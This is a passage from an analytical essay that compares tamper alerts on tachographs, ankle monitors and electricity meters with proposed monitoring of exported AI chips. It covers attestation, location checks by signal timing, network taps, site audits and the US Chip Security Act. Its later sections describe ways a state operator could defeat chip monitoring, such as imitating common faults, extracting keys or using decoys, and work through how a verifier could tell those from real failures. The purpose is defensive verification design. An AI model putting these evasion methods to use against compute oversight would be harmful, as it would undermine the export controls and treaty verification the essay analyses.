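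These records were less useful for showing how the tachograph charts came to be wrong. Drivers had used a magnet and tampered with the clock, but they had also removed charts early and written false names and locations on them. Tracking data can show that a truck moved while its chart recorded rest, but examiners need the chart, the vehicle or a confession to find out which method the driver used.

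When examiners stopped another of the company's drivers later in 2013, the tachograph data showed missing mileage, and he said the device was faulty. A European regulation in force at the time required drivers to keep handwritten records during a breakdown, so an examiner could have tested his claim by asking for those records and for evidence that the company had arranged a repair.

The Holgates had outside records because the company collected them, but an individual usually has to find their own. Michael Matthews in Cook County had video from his brother's basement only because earlier alerts had prompted his brother to install a camera. A court that relies on outside records should consider that one side may have had no opportunity to make any.

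### Whether the court can rely on the device

Thissell also objected to the GPS records. The only witness was a chief probation officer who acknowledged that he was not an expert. Nobody had certified the records, and the defence had no chance to question the staff who made them.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts allowed the records as evidence. Because a probation hearing is not a criminal trial, a judge may rely on second-hand evidence if it is "substantially trustworthy". Staff had written the entries close to the time of the events. Thissell had told them he was at the beach, and his lawyer later conceded that he had driven through a forbidden zone the following week. Because these admissions matched the records, the case only weakly supports relying on an alert that nobody can confirm. The court also strongly recommended that prosecutors use certified copies in future.

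The same court demanded better evidence about the device in a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Matthew Davis* (2021, reproduced by FindLaw). An ankle monitor had placed Davis near a shooting in Boston and recorded speeds that seemed to match the gunman's movements. The manufacturer, BI, had tested how accurately the model measured location but had never formally tested it for speed. The court ruled that the jury should not have heard the speed data and reversed the convictions.

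The court allowed the location data, even though BI's test had been much easier than real use. The company had left a device in one place for six hours in a low-rise area of Colorado, and 98% of the recorded positions fell within 16 feet of its true location. BI had never tested the model in a city, where tall buildings can block the signals, and the company's manual listed an accuracy of only 90 feet. The court held that the jury could decide how much weight to give this difference.

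Under this ruling, if the defence objects to a particular GPS model, the prosecutor must show that the model itself is reliable, not just GPS in general. The prosecutor can do this through tests, for example, or by showing that the model uses the same method as an accepted older one. Davis did not involve a tamper alert, but the same reasoning would apply to one. A strap sensor doesn't measure position, so a location test doesn't show how often the sensor raises false alerts.

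The court has applied the same test to phones. *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Affirms Trial Court's Exclusion of Expert Testimony* (Ankney) describes a murder case in which prosecutors wanted to use an iPhone's location history, which they said placed the phone within 143 feet of the crime scene. The trial judge excluded the evidence after several hearings on the method, and the higher court agreed.

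Brad Drown, a former probation and parole officer, trusts the device far more. In Corrections1's *False tamper alarms*, he writes that "a tamper cannot be accidental" and that he would suspend or fire a supervising officer who believed otherwise. In his view, a judge who finds that an alert was not deliberate has found the equipment defective and must stop all electronic monitoring. Drown fears that doubt about the alerts will encourage wearers to break the rules, and he cites the 46 alerts that preceded David Renz's crimes in Syracuse.

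Drown explains why he wants people to trust the alerts but gives no evidence that they are accurate. He also gives a detailed description of BI's ExacuTrack One, which appears to be the model in the Davis case. Its manufacturer had not tested every measurement the device produced.

His choice between trusting every alert and abandoning monitoring is also unnecessary. Suppose a strap sensor raises one false alert per wearer every five years. Among 3,300 wearers, roughly the number in Massachusetts, that makes 660 false alerts a year. The sensor would still help officers decide whom to visit, but under Drown's rule each false alert would lead to a violation report against someone who had done nothing wrong.

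The defence in Davis argued for the opposite approach, pointing out that the speed function had no known error rate and that outside experts had not reviewed BI's design because it was proprietary. These are good objections when the alert is the only evidence. But if courts excluded every alert without a published error rate, they would exclude nearly all of them, because none of the ankle monitor programmes described earlier has published one. Courts would also lose little by excluding an alert when there is better evidence. If an officer photographs a cut strap on the day of the alert, the court hardly needs the sensor's error rate to find that the strap was cut.

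Drown is right that officers should respond quickly. A prompt visit can stop a dangerous person, and it also preserves evidence that helps a wearer whose strap is intact. Officers can get both benefits without assuming that the wearer caused the alert.

### How the sanction changes the decision

A finding of tampering doesn't determine the punishment. Brown's *Tacho fiddler wins back O-licence after appeal* describes a British haulage firm, DA Lewis UPVC Installations. In May 2010 an examiner found a magnet taped to the gearbox sensor of one of its trucks. The firm's director, David Lewis, pleaded guilty to making a false record and paid a £250 fine and £200 in costs.

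In February 2011 Lewis received an official warning letter. Two months later, the traffic commissioner, who licenses hauliers, summoned him to a public inquiry on the same matter. The commissioner revoked the firm's licence and disqualified Lewis for 18 months. The Upper Tribunal restored the licence solely because reopening the matter after the warning letter was unfair. Nobody disputed that a magnet had been used, and the tribunal agreed that the offence was serious. The decision therefore does not help someone who claims that a tachograph malfunctioned.

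In the R & M Vehicles case, the criminal courts had already settled whether records had been falsified before the traffic commissioner chose a sanction. He gave great weight to the convictions for false records, including the directors' own. He did not find that the directors had specifically told drivers to falsify records, but he held that they had put drivers under undue pressure and should have had systems to detect offences. He asked whether he could trust the company in future and whether its conduct was bad enough to put it out of business. He revoked its licence and disqualified two directors for three months, and the tribunal dismissed their appeal.

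Authorities can also match the sanction to the strength of the evidence. Under the electricity regulations that applied to Himadri Steel, in the state of Jharkhand, the utility disconnects the customer and seizes the evidence if inspectors have sufficient evidence of direct theft. If they only suspect theft, they must seal the old meter in the customer's presence and keep the supply on with a new one. The customer can object before the final bill. This gives the utility a meter to examine and does relatively little harm to an innocent customer. DVSA followed a similar principle when it decided to take no action on isolated "hardware sabotage" messages.

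Malaysia's highest court has ruled that the electricity utility TNB may disconnect a customer only while an offence is continuing. Rahmat Lim's *Federal Court rules electricity supply can only be disconnected* describes the case. TNB found a tampered meter in June 2018, corrected the problem and continued the supply, but then gave notice that it would disconnect the customer in July. Once the meter works properly, disconnection no longer prevents any loss, although the utility can still sue for the unpaid electricity.

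A utility that wrongly disconnects a customer may have to pay compensation, but the customer must prove the loss. Skrine's *Federal Court* describes a case in which TNB wrongly disconnected an ice factory several times over alleged meter tampering. The Court of Appeal agreed that TNB was liable but held that the factory had not proved the damages it claimed. A business in this position needs sales records and invoices as well as evidence about its meter.

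## What carries over to monitored AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but export officials can't easily tell where a chip is once it is abroad, so lawmakers want exported chips to be traceable. Some researchers also want evidence of what the chips compute, so that rival states could check whether each is keeping to an agreement on AI. In both cases the chips sit in a data centre that the monitored party controls, and some will stop reporting.

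### How a chip reports to a verifier

To attest to its identity, a chip needs a secret key that the manufacturer has installed and certified. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with a measurement of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against a list of approved firmware. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

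For location, the main proposal is to time a signal between the chip and several reference servers around the world, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts an upper limit on the distance d in kilometres:

d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t

Suppose a chip in Johor, Malaysia, answers a server in nearby Singapore in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of the server, so it can't be in China. If a cable then breaks and the traffic is rerouted, the answer may take 40 milliseconds. Judging by that delay, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, possibly in southern China, even though nobody has moved it. A fast answer can therefore clear the chip's holder, but a slow one is only weak evidence against them. Even a fast answer locates only the chip's key, so it doesn't show where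 the chip is if somebody has extracted the key.

A chip's workload is harder to attest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But these counters are accessible through the firmware, and engineers designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

The symptoms below are illustrative, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

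| What the verifier sees | Possible fault | Possible interference |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | A power cut, a failed network card or crashed software | Somebody removed the chip or blocked its messages |
| A valid but late answer | A congested or rerouted network | Somebody moved the chip farther away |
| An invalid signature | A corrupted message or damaged key storage | Another device is imitating the chip |
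| Unapproved firmware | An update that is not yet on the approved list | Somebody modified the firmware |
| Two answers from one identity | A mistake at the factory | Somebody copied the key |

A verifier can easily repeat the request. If a message was corrupted in transit, the second attempt will normally pass, so an invalid signature that persists for days deserves more attention than one that occurs once. Repeating the request helps less when a chip does not respond, because the chip could be either dead or stolen.

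### What exists and what is only proposed

Nvidia already sells chips that can attest to their identity. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 for three generations of its data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program that customers install on their servers sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

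Nvidia's monitoring service was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs considered it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing capacity) outside the United States to use the service. By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also planned physical checks at customers' sites, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia did not disclose any penalties or a start date, or explain how auditors would verify a chip's location.

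Location checks are less mature than identity checks. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, before the service was released, Nvidia privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence can show which country a chip is in, but has not confirmed whether this would work against smugglers. Neither article gives an error rate.

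Methods for recognising AI training from outside the chip are still prototypes. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor data. Nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their workloads, so the result has the same weakness as the tests on simulated electricity theft.

Tamper-resistant metering inside the chip is only a proposal. Ansari finds no working prototype and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips have it.

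Using network taps for verification is also at the proposal stage. The taps record the traffic entering and leaving AI servers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the most detailed design discussed here. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of monitoring for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include it in the annual defence bill. It wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

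Congress had not released the final text at that point. An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), accepts several kinds of monitoring, including site audits, declarations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and location checks by signal. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require a remote off switch or any physical change to the chips.

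The committee's March version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires the Commerce Department to make someone report every chip whose monitoring fails to rule out diversion. Under Huizenga's June version, the department "may" include this duty in its rule. If the department leaves it out, a chip could stop answering without anyone having to tell the authorities.

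In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). No written evidence supports his account, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it more believable.

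### Lessons with a counterpart in published designs

Five practices from the older devices seem likely to help with chips. Current designs include parts of them.

| Practice | Closest equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codes for separate symptoms | Fleet Intelligence's separate readings for memory errors, temperature, power and links between chips | Separate categories in the reports to the authorities |
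| A second source outside the chip | Cankaya's network taps, and site audits in Huizenga's amendment | A duty to use more than one source |
| A public register of known defects | Fleet Intelligence's list of approved firmware | A list of faults and of tests that confirm them |
| Deadlines for repair and replacement | "Reasonable time" to verify or repair, in Huizenga's amendment | A number of days |
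| Keeping failed units for joint examination | Control over repair and disposal, under one option in the same amendment | A duty to keep the failed chip |

ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* lists the readings in the first row. They could help explain why a chip stopped reporting. If its temperature and memory errors rose for three days beforehand, a cooling failure is a good explanation. But all the readings pass through one program on the customer's server, so if that program crashes, they all stop at once. Unless the chip signs its readings, a customer who controls the server may also be able to alter them.

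The amendment's reporting duty puts a failed location check and evidence of tampering into the same report. If the Commerce Department adopts the duty unchanged and then counts the reports, the total will be as hard to interpret as the Massachusetts alert figures. The department could avoid this by asking for the symptom and the cause in separate fields.

Cankaya's network taps are a more ambitious second source. Each tap copies the traffic to and from the AI servers and hashes it. The verifier receives the signed hashes, and the data centre's operator keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed computer system. The system repeats the computation and discloses only whether that computation complied with the agreement.

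If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if a software error also makes accurate records fail the check once in 1,000 times, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Cankaya expects verifiers to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false mismatch per million would produce several a day. Random sampling needs few checks, but it only works if the verifier can investigate each mismatch.

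Site audits complement location checks well because they don't depend on network data. The amendment makes the two alternatives, though, so the Commerce Department could accept either one alone. The amendment also calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can prepare. The objection is sound, since an operator could bring diverted chips back for the count, just as a driver can remove a magnet before an inspection.

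A register of defects would have helped some of the drivers whose tachographs raised Stoneridge's false alarms. For chips, Cankaya asks for tests that identify typical false positives and their origin, and the results would supply most of the entries in such a register. Publishing it would be riskier for chips than for trucks, because a state that wants to hide chips could look up which faults the verifier accepts as innocent and imitate one. Each entry should therefore name a physical test for the fault. If an entry says only that version 12 sometimes stops answering after a restart, anybody can use it as an excuse, so it should add that the chip answers again after a technician reloads version 12, which an inspector can check.

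The draft law would be better with two deadlines for a broken chip, a short one for showing an inspector that the chip is still there and a longer one for repairing it. A week's grace for a broken tachograph does little harm, because the truck can't do much in that time to escape later checks, but a server can be in another country by the next day.

The amendment's closest equivalent to custody rules is its option for company declarations, under which the company must keep secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This would show who handled a failed chip, but the company could still scrap the chip before anyone examined it.

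### Whether to rely on the chip at all

A tamper-proof chip would settle many of these cases, but Ansari argues that governments should instead aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it monitors nuclear material. The holder may then be able to interfere with a device, but not without leaving traces that an inspector can find.

The main reason is that nobody can show a chip is tamper-proof against a state. Cankaya considers full assurance against a highly capable opponent unlikely in the near future, since the verifier doesn't know everything the opponent can do. If a verifier relies on a tamper-proof chip and an opponent secretly defeats it, the chip will keep sending valid signatures, and the verifier will have no reason to look further.

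Tamper-proofing can also add new faults. Ansari describes a design by a researcher named Petrie that would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each of which would check a licence before letting part of the chip work. Suppose one block in a million fails each year, and a single failed block stops the chip. About 1% of chips would then stop each year without any tampering, or 1,000 in a fleet of 100,000. A rival design puts one guarded processor between the chip and the outside world. It has far fewer parts that can fail, but if that processor fails, a working chip can no longer communicate.

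According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and would make each chip verify its licence before connecting. This has the same drawback as the British meter that can cut off a customer's supply after a tamper alert, because an honest operator whose chip failed the check would lose the use of it before anyone had investigated.

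Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, and what they find may have an innocent cause. Broken tachograph seals were poor evidence for years for this reason. An agreement that relies on tamper evidence therefore also has to provide for inspectors, quick access and custody of what the inspectors remove.

Cankaya's proposal goes further by not relying on any chip that both sides trust. Each side treats every processor it didn't make as untrusted, even after an inspection. The taps contain several simple processors from different supply chains, which calculate the same hashes from the same traffic. If two processors produce different hashes, at least one is faulty or compromised, and the verifier can demand the stored traffic and recalculate the hash. Guards, cameras and sensors monitor the building and the cabling.

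This design helps distinguish faults from tampering mainly because the evidence comes from equipment that the AI chips can't disturb. An AI chip and the tap can each fail without stopping the other. They still share a building and probably a power supply, so a blackout can stop both.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months, but the draft reports no trial of the whole system. Cankaya also leaves the central problem of this kind of monitoring open, asking readers how to attribute a mismatch to error or malice in a way that satisfies both parties.

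The better approach depends on the opponent. A smuggler who forges shipping papers probably can't extract a key from a Blackwell chip, and the American authorities have little reason to doubt Nvidia's certificates, so attestation plus unannounced site visits seems adequate for export controls. Cankaya's argument is stronger for two rival governments, which would have much better reasons to distrust each other's chips.

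### Where the comparison breaks down

A truck driver who fakes a breakdown has one truck and little chance to practise. Cankaya warns that a state, by contrast, could build a copy of the monitoring system and rehearse in secret until its fake faults looked like real ones. An alert is evidence of tampering only if tampering is more likely than a fault to produce it. If a state imitates a common fault exactly, and no more often than the fault occurs naturally, the alert is about equally likely whether or not the state is cheating, so it barely changes the probability of cheating. Only evidence that is harder to imitate, such as a physical count, can change that probability much.

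Imitating malfunctions also weakens deterrence. Cankaya's simple rule is that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the loss is three times the gain and the verifier notices 90% of violations. The expected loss is 2.7 times the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the state can pass off four out of five detected violations as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 0.54 times the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

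Chips also fail in groups much more than trucks or ankle monitors do, because they share racks, cooling, power and firmware. In a data centre with 4,000 chips, an average of 0.5% might stay silent after a power failure. If the chips failed independently, about 20 would be silent each time, and 200 would practically never happen. But if the chips were powered through 20 panels of 200 chips each, and each panel had a 0.5% chance of failing in a blackout, the average would still be 20, yet about one blackout in ten would silence at least 200 chips. A verifier who assumed independence would treat an ordinary electrical fault as proof of tampering.

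The only data in an electricity meter that a customer might not want a laboratory to see is their consumption. An AI server may hold a company's models and its customers' data, both of which a rival state would want. Wiping the server's memory before a laboratory examines it protects this information, but can also erase the logs that show why the chip failed. The parties would have to agree beforehand which logs to copy before the wipe and who may read them.

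The manufacturer's evidence is less useful here than in the tachograph cases. Stoneridge had a commercial interest in its customers, but it did not answer to one side in a conflict between states. Nvidia is an American company that issues the certificates and runs the servers for its own location checks. China's internet regulator has questioned it about possible backdoors (hidden means of access), which Nvidia denies having built. If Nvidia told an international body that 200 Chinese-held chips had failed suspiciously, or that 200 American-held ones had failed without tampering, China would have reason to doubt it.

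A utility can ask a court to order an inspection, and a probation officer can seek a warrant. The United States can punish its own exporters under export law and refuse further chips to a foreign customer, but it can't compel another state to open a data centre. Access therefore has to be part of the agreement. Cankaya proposes a series of steps, agreed in advance and each with more disclosure than the last, that would always end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

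That last requirement is too strict. Many ankle-monitor tamper alerts in Massachusetts stayed unexplained, even though the straps were easy to inspect. A procedure that must find either malfunction or tampering will sometimes produce the wrong finding. The parties should allow a third result, "unresolved", and decide beforehand how to respond to it, for example with a year of more frequent inspections at that site.

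Finally, verifiers would have few confirmed cases of cheating to learn from, so they would struggle to estimate what share of cheating the system detects. Those cases would also tend to come from wherever inspectors had already looked, the same bias that distorts records of electricity theft. Verifiers could measure the false alarm rate fairly well, because a fleet of 100,000 honest chips produces plenty of innocent failures.

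Staged tests can fill part of this gap. If two states let each other's inspectors secretly remove chips from a trial site, and the system detected all 60 removals, the states could be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of such removals. That estimate would cover only the removal methods the inspectors had thought of.

### Two hundred silent chips

Suppose a data centre with 4,000 chips loses power at 02:10. When the power returns, 3,800 chips report within an hour and 200 do not, which the operator blames on the blackout.

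The easiest evidence to get is the time of each chip's last message. If the 200 chips stopped reporting at 02:10 with all the others, the blackout may have damaged them, but if they stopped at 01:50, the blackout can't be the original cause. The grid company can confirm that there was a blackout, but this helps the operator only a little, since somebody planning to remove chips might wait for a real blackout or arrange one. In a state-run system, the grid company may also answer to the same government as the operator.

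The verifier would next check the wiring plan. If all 200 chips are wired to one panel and the electrician finds that panel burnt out, the fault explains the pattern. A blackout is a poor explanation if the chips are spread over all 20 panels and are all the newest model in the building. A firmware error that affects only that model would still be possible, and a register of defects would help the verifier check for it.

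The verifier then has three explanations to separate.

| Evidence | Power damage | Somebody removed the chips | The chips are running without reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use after the restart | Lower | Lower | About as before |
| Network taps on those servers | No traffic | No traffic | Traffic, unless somebody has bypassed the taps |
| Count of serial numbers on site | 200 present | Chips missing | 200 present |
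| Test with a new power supply | Some or all answer | No chips to test | They answer, or someone has altered them |

The 200 chips would fill 25 servers of eight. If each server draws 10 kW under load, the building should use about 250 kW less than before. The building's meter can easily measure this drop, provided the other servers are as busy as they were. Broken chips and missing chips would both cause it, so an inspector still has to count the chips.

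Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance of cheating at 5%, and that a count would find all 200 chips in 98% of innocent cases and 10% of cheating cases, say because the operator had decoys. Finding all 200 would then reduce the chance of cheating to about 0.5%. Suppose instead that the operator refuses the inspection, and that 20% of honest operators would do the same to protect secrets, compared with 80% of cheats. The refusal would raise the chance of cheating from 5% to only about 17%, which is a good reason to press for access but far from proof.

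Replacement parts can provide some of the best evidence. If a technician fits a new power supply while both sides watch and the chips respond with their original keys, power damage is by far the most likely explanation for those chips' failure. The verifier should also ask for the old power supplies, since a genuine surge normally leaves damage. Replacing the chips themselves needs more care, because an operator who receives 200 new chips and keeps the 200 "dead" ones could end up with 400 working chips. The supplier should therefore hand over each new chip only in exchange for an old one.

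How thoroughly the verifier should investigate also depends on how much computation the chips could have done. Over two weeks, 200 chips provide 67,200 chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the total is about 10²³, or 1% of the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. One incident of this size would not matter much under a treaty that limits large models, but a hundred in a year could, so the verifier should keep records across sites instead of closing each case by itself.

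Some duties could apply whether or not anyone has established intent, just as a driver must write down hours when a tachograph fails. The operator would have to report the 200 silent chips within a day, leave them where they are, let an inspector count them within three days, and keep them switched off until both sides had examined them. An honest operator loses almost nothing by leaving broken chips switched off. An operator who has moved the chips can't produce them for the count, and the verifier can act on that breach without proving why they went silent.
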